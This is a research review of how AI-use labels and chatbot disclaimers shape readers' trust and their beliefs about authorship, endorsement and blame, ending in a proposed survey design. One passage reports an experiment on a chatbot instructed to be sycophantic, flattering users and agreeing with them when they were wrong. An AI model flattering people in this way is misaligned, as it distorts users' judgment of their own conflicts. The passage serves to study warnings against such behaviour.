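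A label may lower trust without making a message less persuasive. Participants in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by DiGiuseppe and Robison all knew they were talking to a machine, and most groups still changed their minds considerably. But neither experiment included people who thought they were talking to a human, so neither can show how much this knowledge reduced persuasion. Studies of labelled posts disagree. LeeYouk describes work by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels about AI use reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. In a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang, an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found a text.

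### Wording, detail and credit

Readers can infer more from an AI label than it states. Altay and Gilardi found that people were more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false, and attributed this to readers assuming that AI had done everything without human supervision. The label seems to have changed beliefs about authorship, and that assumption would be wrong for an article that a journalist wrote and a model only polished.

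Creators worry about the same thing. The magazine creator in LeeYouk's interviews hadn't disclosed using AI to extend pictures to fit a layout, partly for fear that viewers would assume the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another artist recalled the backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours.

More precise label wording might help. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguished labels describing how a post was made from labels warning that it may mislead, and found that the warnings did more to discourage sharing. Li and Lu found that readers accepted a generated news picture more readily when the outlet said it used the picture to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gamage and colleagues as showing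 that a label's wording, position and appearance all affect how people interpret it.

More detail can also backfire. In the laboratory study *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles that carried no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. For articles produced mostly by AI, the one-line notice was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed notice listed what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

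Readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed notice. Both notices made readers more likely to check an article's source, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version. The sample was too small to show that a one-line notice is harmless. The detailed notice also differed from it in several ways, so we can't tell whether readers disliked the list of AI tasks, the company-style language or the reminder that errors were possible. Participants were told to read the notices, which many people on a real news site would skip.

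LeeYouk's prototype social media feed, *Unspectacular Feed*, replaces the single label with something more like film credits. Creators can record which AI techniques they used and why, attach the original photograph and the prompts, and mark the parts of the picture that AI generated. Viewers can blur those parts, see the result of an automatic AI detector, and look up how the creator has credited AI in the past.

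LeeYouk tested the system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators said the system helped them explain their decisions precisely. Viewers used the credits and the creator's history to decide whom to trust, and said they had become more aware of partly generated pictures. But approving of a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed, which is sensible, since a creator can be completely open about having invented a scene.

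The credits fit the way people share work with AI better than a label that only distinguishes "AI" from "not AI". They could show that a person took the photograph and a model added the smoke. The study was too small to establish that the credits give viewers more accurate beliefs about who did what, and creators with something to hide would have little reason to fill in the form.

### When the label is missing

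Most AI-assisted content carries no label, and readers tend to credit it to a person. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people unlabelled posts, some of which AI had revised. Participants identified AI's involvement with 49% accuracy, about chance, and when unsure they assumed that a human had written the post. On average, AI revision did not detectably change how trustworthy the posts seemed. However, readers rated posts as more trustworthy when the researchers had asked the model to add a new idea. The rating scale included whether "the author" knew the topic, so readers seem to have credited the person with the idea the model added.

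Readers who suspect AI may be judging quality rather than authorship. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine learning expertise to assess summaries of research papers. Those who had to guess how much AI had contributed couldn't do so reliably, but they gave higher ratings to summaries they believed a human had written. Their beliefs may have changed their ratings, or they may have blamed AI for summaries they already disliked.

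Book reviews suggest that the second explanation is sometimes right. Dibia analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-generated. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and under 6% in every other category. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. The reviews show that some readers raise the question of authorship without being asked, but treating every such comment as a belief about who wrote the book would overstate how many readers hold that belief.

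Labels can also change what people believe about unlabelled content. Mitrevska and colleagues describe earlier research which found that when some posts carried fact-checking warnings, posts without one gained credibility. This happened even after researchers explained how they chose which posts to label. AI labels seem to have a similar effect. LeeYouk cites a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated. But people also became more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled generated ones. They treated a label about how a picture was made as evidence of whether the claim was true.

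The effect on unlabelled content is a serious drawback because platforms fail to label much AI content. LeeYouk reports an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. They uploaded files with standard AI provenance signals, and only 61% received a label. Of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that experts had identified, 33% had a label.

Suppose a label lowers belief in a deepfake by 20 points, while the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in an unlabelled deepfake by 10. If platforms label 33 of every 100, the average change in belief is

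(0.33 × −20) + (0.67 × 10) ≈ 0.

The labels would then have no overall effect on belief in deepfakes, although they would appear very effective in an experiment that tested only labelled deepfakes. The figures of 20 and 10 are invented, but at this rate of labelling, a rise about half as large as the drop would cancel the benefit.

Legislators have nevertheless made labels compulsory in some places. According to LeeYouk, the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content and disclosure of deepfakes, with exceptions for some standard edits, and California's AI Transparency Act requires covered companies to embed hidden disclosures in generated audiovisual content and to offer visible ones. A hidden mark can satisfy part of either law without changing what viewers see.

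False labels are a further risk because viewers often can't check them. Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and generated faces with a true label, a false label or no label, while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Labels drew attention within a fraction of a second, and false ones produced a stronger brain response of a type linked to reconsidering what one has seen. Viewers may have sensed that the false labels were wrong, since the researchers had picked generated faces that people in an earlier test could recognise as AI. With more convincing faces, a false label might go unnoticed. The recordings show that labels affect how people look at a face, but they don't show whether labels change whom people believe made the picture.

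### What trust ratings leave out

Most of this research measures trust, credibility or persuasion. The next table lists the questions used in several of the studies and how close each was to a question about authorship.

| Study | Main ratings | Question about who was behind the content |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Trust in the chatbot, its objectivity, the participant's own opinion | A check that people remembered the chatbot's name and country |
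| Landrum and colleagues | Credibility of the advice, competence of the source | A check that people knew the stated source |
| Nakano and colleagues | Trustworthiness, competence and likeability of "the author" | None |
| Prajod and colleagues | Whether the article and outlet were fair, unbiased and accurate | None |
| Joos and colleagues | Trustworthiness and transparency | Whether a human wrote the whole post |
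| Akpinar and colleagues | Quality and trustworthiness | How much AI had contributed |

The last two studies measured only one belief about authorship, whether AI was involved, and neither tested whether a label changed it. None of the six studies included endorsement among its main ratings.

A drop in trust could have several causes. Suppose the shop from the earlier example adds the notice "AI wrote this reply" to its chatbot, and customers trust the replies less. Some may have thought an employee was typing, so the notice changed their minds about authorship. Others may have already known it was a chatbot, and the notice only reminded them that chatbots make mistakes, without changing their minds about authorship or endorsement. A third group may have changed its mind about endorsement, concluding that nobody at the shop stands behind the replies. A trust rating would be the same for all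 three groups.

Trust and endorsement could move in opposite directions. In their detailed notice for lightly edited articles, Prajod and colleagues told readers that everything had been "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human journalist before publication". Readers who believed this should have become more certain that the newspaper endorsed the article, even as they trusted it less. In Nakano and colleagues' study, some readers learned that AI had generated or edited 100% of a letter, then rated "the author" again. They may have been rating the person who sent the letter, the model, or a human writer they no longer believed existed.

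Several studies also leave out people who missed the cue. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 of 443 participants for failing questions about what they had seen, including the chatbot's name and country. Landrum and colleagues deleted the data of anyone who couldn't identify the source of the advice. Excluding these people makes sense when studying how people react to a name they have noticed, but the results can't show how much a small logo or label changes beliefs among everyone who uses a product, since some users never notice it. If only half of users notice a label, and it changes the beliefs of 30% of those who do, it changes the beliefs of 15% of all users.

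## Do disclaimers change beliefs about endorsement and responsibility?

A disclaimer denies something about a piece of content, such as that a company approved it or that it is reliable, whereas an AI label describes how the content was made. Companies put several kinds of disclaimer on AI products, sometimes in a single sentence, and each kind concerns a different belief. The examples below are notices the shop from earlier could post beside its chatbot.

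| What it denies | Example | Belief it should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | "Not approved by the newspapers we link to" | The newspaper endorses the answer |
| Accuracy | "This assistant can make mistakes" | The answer is correct |
| Expertise | "This assistant is not an electrician" | The answer comes from someone who knows about heaters |
| Liability | "We accept no responsibility for losses" | The shop has to pay for the heater |

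A customer could believe all four notices without changing her mind about who wrote the answer, because none of them concerns authorship.

### Where a disclaimer can fail

A disclaimer can change a belief only if people notice it, understand it, believe it and see that it is relevant to the judgment they are making.

Many people don't notice disclaimers. In a 1994 study that Beebe and colleagues describe, 600 doctors and pharmacists received a 12-page brochure from a subsidiary of Schering AG, a West German drug company. In one version, a footnote on the third page denied any connection with the American company Schering. Another version left out the word "not", so the footnote claimed a connection. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, report that fewer people believed in the connection after receiving the version that claimed it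 than after receiving the version that denied it. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone read the footnote.

People who notice a disclaimer can misunderstand it. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment on a correction that US regulators ordered for Listerine mouthwash. Thirty-six people remembered the correction, but 39% of their answers showed a misunderstanding that harmed their opinion of Listerine on unrelated points. People may also disbelieve a disclaimer, though this is harder to document. For example, someone who is sure that every shirt with a university's logo needs a licence might dismiss "not affiliated" as legal boilerplate.

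A reader can also believe a disclaimer and still give the same answer as someone who never saw it. In the 1980s, Jacob Jacoby and Robert Raskopf showed 1,471 people replica American football jerseys, some with a label that read "Not authorized or sponsored by the N.F.L." They asked whether the maker "had to" get permission. The share who said yes was 58% without the label and 59.1% with it. Jacoby and Raskopf concluded that the label had almost no effect on confusion. But someone who believed the label could still think the maker had needed permission and had broken the rules by not getting it. Their question was about the law, like the one a judge rejected in the insulin pen case, so it was a poor test of whether the label changed beliefs about actual approval.

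These losses multiply. Suppose 60% of users notice a disclaimer, 80% of those understand it, 90% of those believe it, and half of those change their minds. The disclaimer then changes the minds of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 22% of all users. Printing it so large that everyone notices would raise the figure only to 36%.

### "Not affiliated with"

American courts were once fairly optimistic about disclaimers of affiliation. In 1978 a federal appeals court in New York let a vacuum cleaner company quote *Consumer Reports* in television commercials, which were to include a notice that the magazine didn't endorse the company's products. The same court had changed its approach by 1987, when, in a dispute between the television channels HBO and Showtime, it put a "heavy burden" on the advertiser to prove that a disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion. It cited the football jersey study, and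 other courts followed its approach.

Jacoby and Morrin (1998), in *Not Manufactured or Authorized by …*, reviewed how disclaimers had fared in recent federal trademark cases. They argued that even a prominent, repeated disclaimer may fail because people ignore information that doesn't seem relevant to their goals. For example, a shopper who wants a shirt in her team's colours may ignore a disclaimer because she doesn't care who licensed the shirt.

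The question came up again recently when Penn State University sued Vintage Brand, an online clothing company that sells goods with old Penn State logos. The university no longer uses the logos, and Vintage Brand argues that they are in the public domain. Early in the case, Judge Matthew Brann considered whether a disclaimer might be the right remedy instead of a ban. He worried about the circularity described earlier, and suggested that if shoppers assume the university's approval only because they misunderstand the law, courts should correct that belief instead of perpetuating it.

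Beebe and colleagues modelled two experiments on this dispute. To stop participants from looking up the case, they invented a shop called Nostalgia Brands that sold a T-shirt with an old University of Notre Dame logo. They recruited 302 Americans in September 2023 and 498 more in April 2024 through the survey site Prolific. Participants imagined shopping for a T-shirt and looked at the product page on a smartphone. They then answered Eveready questions about the shirt's source, affiliation and approval. Anyone who mentioned Notre Dame in at least one answer counted as confused.

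The researchers randomly varied the disclaimer. The standard version appeared in small print above the shirt and read "Nostalgia Brands not affiliated with or sponsored by the University of Notre Dame." Some people who saw it then had to type out a fuller statement, which denied that the university had put out, approved or sponsored the shirt or had any connection with it. In the second experiment, another group saw the fuller statement but only had to click a box to confirm they had read it. A further group saw a bold, yellow-highlighted line in capitals instead of the small print, "NOTRE DAME LOGO USED WITHOUT PERMISSION."

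| What participants saw | Confused, first experiment | Confused, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 71% | 73% |
| Small print | 29% | 28% |
| Bold line | not tested | 36% |
| Small print, then a box to click | not tested | 9% |
| Small print, then a statement to type | 8% | 3% |

The small print alone removed more than half of the confusion. Beebe and colleagues still say that it failed to dispel confusion, because courts generally find infringement when 20% to 30% of people are confused. Their conclusion depends on the very high starting rate. If small print removed the same proportion from a starting rate of 40%, about 16% of people would still be confused, and many courts would not find infringement at that level.

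Most of the remaining confusion was about endorsement. In the second experiment, small print cut the share of people who thought Notre Dame put out the shirt from 22% to 5%, and the share who thought it was affiliated with the shirt or sponsored it from 56% to 22%. The bold line did eight points worse than the small print, though that gap could be due to chance. Beebe and colleagues suspect it did worse because it gave no information about the relationship between the shop and the university. Some people may also have doubted that a shop would openly admit to using a logo without permission.

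The click box seems easy to add, but the experiment probably overstates how well it works. The statement that participants confirmed used almost the same words as the survey questions that followed. They had just read that the shirt was not "affiliated or connected with" Notre Dame, and then had to say whether it was "affiliated or connected with" anyone. They could have answered correctly by repeating the statement, without thinking about the shirt. People in this group also saw a second notice, with fuller wording, so we can't tell how much the click itself contributed. Including a group that saw the second notice without having to click would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

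Beebe and colleagues point out other limits. Participants weren't spending their own money, and they might have paid less attention than real shoppers, or more because the researchers were paying them. If every online shop added such a box, people might start clicking without reading, as many already do with terms of service. The results come only from smartphones. The percentages in the table leave out 35 people in the first experiment and 82 in the second who failed an attention check. Including them in the second experiment raised the click box rate only from 9% to 10%, but the typing rate from 3% to 8%.

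The experiments also can't show that disclaimers would undo the circularity that worried Judge Brann. Participants answered questions about one shirt moments after learning about it. Nobody asked them a month later about a different university's shirt or about what the law requires.

### When a true statement misleads

A Florida rule on dental advertising shows what can happen when a disclaimer concerns expertise. Any licensed dentist in the state may fit dental implants. The American Academy of Implant Dentistry (AAID) awards credentials to dentists with extra training in implants, but dentists who advertised these credentials had to state that neither the state dental board nor the American Dental Association recognised implant dentistry as a specialty. They also had to state that the AAID was "not recognized as a bona fide specialty accrediting organization".

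Green and Armstrong tested this disclaimer for a lawsuit. In November 2007, interviewers in three Florida shopping malls showed 317 people two mock Yellow Pages advertisements and asked which dentist they would recommend to a friend who needed an implant. Dr Reed had AAID credentials, while Dr Smith listed no training in implants. When Dr Reed's advertisement had no disclaimer, 13% of people chose Dr Smith, compared with 21% when it carried Florida's disclaimer. A third group saw a milder disclaimer written by the researchers.

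The eight-point difference is uncertain because it comes from only 112 people who saw no disclaimer and 100 who saw Florida's. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the disclaimer may have had no effect on people's choices. The increase was larger among women (from 13% to 28%) than among men (from 14% to 15%), but those groups were even smaller. Green and Armstrong also oppose mandatory disclaimers in principle and argue in the same article that free markets protect consumers better.

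Half of the participants kept the advertisements while they answered questions. Among those who saw Florida's disclaimer, people who kept the advertisement were much more likely to accept false statements that damaged the AAID's credibility. More time with the text seems to have made the misunderstanding worse, so drawing attention to this disclaimer wouldn't have helped. People apparently took "not recognized as a bona fide" organisation to imply that the AAID was bogus, when the sentence described only its standing with two other bodies.

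Green and Armstrong also reviewed 18 earlier experiments and concluded that mandated messages had increased confusion in all of them. But some of the details are more favourable to warnings. In one experiment on an energy supplement, the standard notice that regulators hadn't evaluated the product's claims made no difference to 78 supplement users. A specific caution that too large a dose could cause a heart attack or stroke made the product seem less safe, but also more effective.

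A chatbot's statement "I am not a doctor" resembles the notice that failed. It is true, but it leaves readers to work out what it implies. Some may conclude that the chatbot's medical advice is unreliable, and others only that it has no licence.

### "Can make mistakes"

Accuracy warnings are the most familiar disclaimers on AI products. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning can increase doubt without affecting the other two.

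Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a disclaimer familiar to ChatGPT users. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other that was attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

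This doesn't prove that the notice is useless, because the interval around the result runs from about half the odds of switching to more than double. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice less weight than people usually give advisers in such experiments, so they may have learned nothing new from the notice. It might have had more effect on people who trusted ChatGPT more to begin with.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in a much larger experiment. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. This made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control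 group saw none. The first group's banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second group's warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The researchers registered their plan in advance. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers varied. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.

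| Rating | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | below 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | below 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | below 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

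The AI notice made no detectable difference to any of the outcomes measured. Both flattery warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither had a statistically clear effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings, since the warnings didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it has flattered them.

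The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The effects on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) were close in size to the effects on perceived objectivity (−0.11). The 95% intervals for that belief extended to about −0.20, so the experiment can't exclude an effect as large as the one on trust. The evidence that a warning helps little is firmer for willingness to make amends, at least with the longest warning, where the interval excluded any improvement of more than 0.09. All participants used the flattering chatbot, so the claim that it influenced them rests on earlier experiments.

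Other studies had similar results. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Spearing and others in which discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. Bo and others gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures each reduced excessive reliance in at least some settings, but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. The disclaimer applied equally to every answer, so it couldn't show which ones were wrong.

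More specific information may work better. In three fields, people got better at catching an AI's mistakes when researchers described the kinds of task on which it tended to fail. The shop could replace "can make mistakes" with "often wrong about electrical safety", although it may be reluctant to tell customers that.

Signals attached to individual answers also have problems. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users a sample answer with a confidence rating, a list of sources, both or neither. The signals had small effects on first impressions, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews with eight users, one person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer and they didn't need to, so a rating meant to guide checking could lead some people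 to skip it.

### Walters v OpenAI

In *Walters v OpenAI*, a Georgia judge gave accuracy warnings considerable weight. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. When he started a new conversation and gave it only a link, it replied that it couldn't open web pages. When he kept trying, it invented a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

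The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: a "reasonable reader in Riehl's position" couldn't have taken the text as stating actual facts about Walters, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could recover no damages. He had admitted that he suffered no actual harm.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists the warnings Riehl had received. One appeared when users signed up or logged in, and another was in the terms of use. A third was always visible below the text box and read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

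Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation. But he would probably have found out just as quickly without a warning on the screen, because he was on the foundation's board, had received its press release about the lawsuit that day, had the real complaint, and had been a friend of Walters for more than a decade. The case therefore can't show how much the warnings contributed.

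An employer who looked Walters up before hiring him would have seen the same warnings but known none of this. The judge's reasoning covers a reasonable user "like Riehl", and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the court didn't set a general test for AI users. Goldman points out that if standard warnings were generally enough to defeat a defamation claim, there would be no point in bringing one against an AI company.

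There is limited evidence that a typical user checks answers before believing them. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans who used chatbots at least monthly. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. These are self-reports, so respondents may have overstated how careful they are. The medical students were wary of ChatGPT, as the court supposed a reasonable user would be. This supports the court's view of experienced users, but the students were equally wary without the warning, which casts doubt on the importance the court gave to the notice.

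A reader can also take a warning seriously and still believe the accusation. If the employer thinks one in ten ChatGPT answers is false, she would still consider it 90% likely that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement, which is more than enough to lose him the job. She would need a reason to think this sentence was among the false ones to discount it.

However, survey results can't determine what a reasonable reader should do. A court could hold that people ought to verify a damaging claim about someone even if few do. The judges in Munich took nearly the opposite view and held Google liable even if users could check the claim.

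In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss a Delaware lawsuit by an activist who says that Google's AI products falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google pointed to a disclaimer about the accuracy of its AI's answers. According to the complaint, one person approached Starbuck after an answer from Google's AI led them to believe that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The court had to assume at this stage that such allegations were true. If Starbuck can prove this one, his case will include a reader who believed the AI's answer, which Walters's case did not.

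### Blaming the user

"Check important info" is an instruction as well as a warning. If the shop had posted it, the customer might have blamed herself for not checking whether the heater was safe, while still thinking that a machine wrote the answer and that the shop approved of it. So a disclaimer could shift blame to the user without changing beliefs about authorship or endorsement. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Ibrahim, Kıyak and Warren and their colleagues measured trust, opinions and decisions, but didn't ask whom participants would blame for a mistake.

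Earlier results make the effect plausible. People blamed Robin for publishing harmful text after barely reading it, so they seem to hold people responsible for skipping a check. Some participants in Shi and colleagues' interviews also thought that a disclaimer made a company's responsibility less clear. But very few people in YouGov's poll considered customers most to blame for a chatbot's errors, though the published question didn't mention a warning.

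A warning might also increase blame on the company, because it shows that the company knew about the problem. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking story, participants gave a high causal rating to a developer that found a danger in its own tests and released the system anyway. A customer could likewise ask why a shop that knows its chatbot makes mistakes lets it answer questions about electrical safety. Researchers would have to measure blame for the user, deployer and developer separately to find out which effect is stronger.

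A disclaimer may change how much blame the user gets, but it is a weak argument against someone who never saw it. Walters didn't type the question or agree to ChatGPT's terms of use. The same problem arises when a user copies an answer into an email without the disclaimer. Beebe and colleagues describe a similar gap in trademark law, where a disclaimer on a shirt's product page doesn't inform people who later see the shirt in the street.

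Liability disclaimers concern who must put things right, and courts don't have to accept them. Blanchard and colleagues cite the Air Canada case, which the airline lost even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website, as a sign that disclosure offers companies limited protection. A customer may not know that such a notice can fail in court. If a shop's notice says that it accepts no responsibility for its chatbot's advice, she may wrongly believe that the shop isn't responsible and give up on a refund that a court would have ordered.

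## How should a study of AI attribution be designed?

A "may make mistakes" notice could lead users to think that the company doesn't stand behind an answer, or that they themselves must bear the consequences of an error. It could also change neither belief. Earlier experiments on such notices measured trust, opinions and decisions, so they can't distinguish these outcomes. A better study would test whether the disclaimer changes whom users of a branded assistant name as the author, endorser and party responsible for its answers. ChatGPT is a sensible brand to test because many people use it and because OpenAI both built it and offers it to the public, which leaves participants only one company to consider.

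### Who takes part

The study population is adults in the United Kingdom who have used an AI chatbot in the past month. They see chatbot disclaimers and may have to decide whom to blame for a wrong answer. Warren and colleagues used a similar rule in their American survey. To get 1,000 usable responses, they turned away 1,586 people who used AI less than monthly and dropped another 334 after quality checks.

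The screening question shouldn't mention ChatGPT. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) explain why in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, using an imaginary dispute over Sunshine orange juice. Asking people whether they buy Sunshine may reveal who commissioned the survey, or give them a name they later repeat. Asking which brands they buy is safer. The chatbot survey can ask which of several things people have done online in the past month, and list "used an AI chatbot" between booking travel and paying a bill. The list should also include a service that doesn't exist, so researchers can exclude anyone who claims to have used it.

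An ordinary online panel, whose members are paid to take surveys, is good enough for the main comparison. Its members may not be typical chatbot users, but the researchers assign them to groups at random, so apart from chance, the groups should differ only in what they see. Diamond and colleagues accept such samples for experiments, though they prefer random samples for precise estimates of how many people in a population hold a belief.

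A panel can still give misleading results if it overrepresents a group that reacts unusually. For example, frequent chatbot users may have stopped reading disclaimers, and they are common on panels. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Researchers should recruit enough daily, weekly and monthly users to report the disclaimer's effect on each group.

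### A chat that people use themselves

Many experiments on blame gave people a story about an AI and asked them to judge it. Warren and colleagues came closer to real use by having participants look at a screenshot of a phone conversation for at least 30 seconds, but someone else had asked the question in it. Seymour and colleagues found that Copilot users often blamed their own prompts for a poor reply, which participants can't do if they haven't written a prompt.

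A live chatbot would solve this problem, but it would give participants different answers, and the company could change the model during the study. Seymour and colleagues didn't control which version of Copilot their participants used, which probably did little harm in interviews about general beliefs. In an experiment, random assignment would spread the different answers across the groups, but the variation would still add noise and make the study hard to repeat.

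A working replica of a chat page is a good compromise. The researchers assign each participant to find out how to care for a snake plant (a topic that Warren and colleagues used), plan a museum visit, or learn how to wash a wool jumper. Participants type the question in their own words, and the page returns an answer prepared for that task. Each answer contains a mistake that could cost the user about £30, such as advice to water the snake plant every day. Using three tasks makes the result less dependent on one odd answer. None of the mistakes is dangerous if a participant leaves before the researchers correct it.

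ChatGPT should write the prepared answers, because if the researchers wrote them, a participant who named a human author would be right. The researchers can collect genuine mistakes or, if those are too rare, ask ChatGPT to include one. At the end, they correct the mistake and tell participants that the page was a replica.

### Four groups

Half of the participants see ChatGPT's name and logo, and the other half see an invented brand, say Larkwell, on an otherwise identical page. Within each group, a random half see a warning under the text box that names their brand, "ChatGPT may make mistakes" or "Larkwell may make mistakes". The rest see a neutral line of the same size in the same place, such as "Press Enter to send your message", so that participants with and without the warning differ in what the line says but not in whether they have one to read.

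This disclaimer leaves out the instruction "Check important info" from ChatGPT's own notice, because the instruction might shift blame to users and the study couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the warning. A fifth group could test the full notice.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with the disclaimer and ChatGPT with the neutral line | The disclaimer's effect for a familiar brand |
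| Larkwell with the disclaimer and Larkwell with the neutral line | The disclaimer's effect for an unknown brand |
| ChatGPT and Larkwell, both with the neutral line | The effect of the ChatGPT name and everything people associate with it |
| The disclaimer's effect for ChatGPT minus its effect for Larkwell | Whether the effect depends on the brand |

Larkwell, the control stimulus for the ChatGPT name, is a good control in one respect, because nobody can associate it with a company they already know. In a case involving the car-care company Turtle Wax, an appeals court preferred a control brand whose name suggested no particular owner to one with a well-known owner.

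But an unknown brand differs from ChatGPT in several ways, since people have no experience of it and may trust it less. In a dispute over a football team called the Baltimore Colts, the control name was "Baltimore Horses", which the court recognised was a less attractive name for a team. Some participants may also assume that Larkwell runs on OpenAI's model, since many apps do.

Regular ChatGPT users have also seen its disclaimer many times and will remember it even if the study doesn't show it, so the ChatGPT group with the neutral line isn't a true no-disclaimer group. If the disclaimer has less effect for ChatGPT than for Larkwell, people may be ignoring warnings about a brand they trust, or they may have learned this one long ago. Comparing new and long-standing ChatGPT users would help to show which, but not conclusively, because those users differ in other ways.

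### The questionnaire

The chat disappears before the questions begin. If it stayed on the screen, participants could search it for answers, and the disclaimer would get more attention than it does in normal use. Participants then read this instruction: "We want to know what you think, so please don't guess. You can name one person, company or thing, or more than one. You can also answer 'no one' or 'don't know'." The last two answers also appear as buttons beside each text box.

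The first questions are open.

| When | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before participants learn of the mistake | "Who or what, if anyone, do you think wrote the answer you got?" | Authorship |
| Before participants learn of the mistake | "Who, if anyone, do you think approves of that answer?" | Endorsement |
| Afterwards | "Who or what, if anyone, deserves blame for the loss?" | Responsibility: blame |
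| Afterwards | "Who, if anyone, should have to make up the loss?" | Responsibility: putting things right |
| Afterwards | "If you wanted to complain, where would you send your complaint?" | Materiality |

Between the second and third questions, people in the plant group read: "The answer contained a mistake. Snake plants need very little water. Imagine that you followed the advice and had to spend £30 on a new plant." This comes after the questions about authorship and endorsement because it may overwhelm the effect of a small disclaimer, as it did with the signals that Warren and colleagues tested. The disclaimer may therefore have less effect on the last three questions than on the first two.

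An imagined loss is better here than a real one, although a real one would be more convincing. If the researchers offered a £1 bonus for a correct quiz answer and the assistant's mistake cost participants the money, many people would reasonably blame the researchers, who set the quiz and held the money.

The phrase "who or what, if anyone" is clumsy, but it avoids suggesting an answer. Diamond and colleagues discuss a survey question about "which company or store" put out a shirt. That wording implied that the answer had to be one or the other. Asking "Which company wrote this answer?" would similarly discourage people from naming the AI, themselves or no one.

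Offering a "don't know" option also reduces guessing. Diamond and colleagues report that listing it commonly increases the share of people who choose it by 20% to 25%. A filter question, which first asks whether people have an opinion, would reduce guessing further, but some people who do have one say they don't to avoid a harder question.

Closed questions come next, and participants can't go back to change their earlier answers. If the closed questions came first, their lists would supply names that people might not have thought of. In one survey that Diamond and colleagues describe, 62% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list of the most important things for children to learn, but only 5% gave that answer to an open question.

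For each judgment, participants answer yes, no or don't know for each of these parties:

- You, because of what you typed
- The AI itself
- The company behind the assistant
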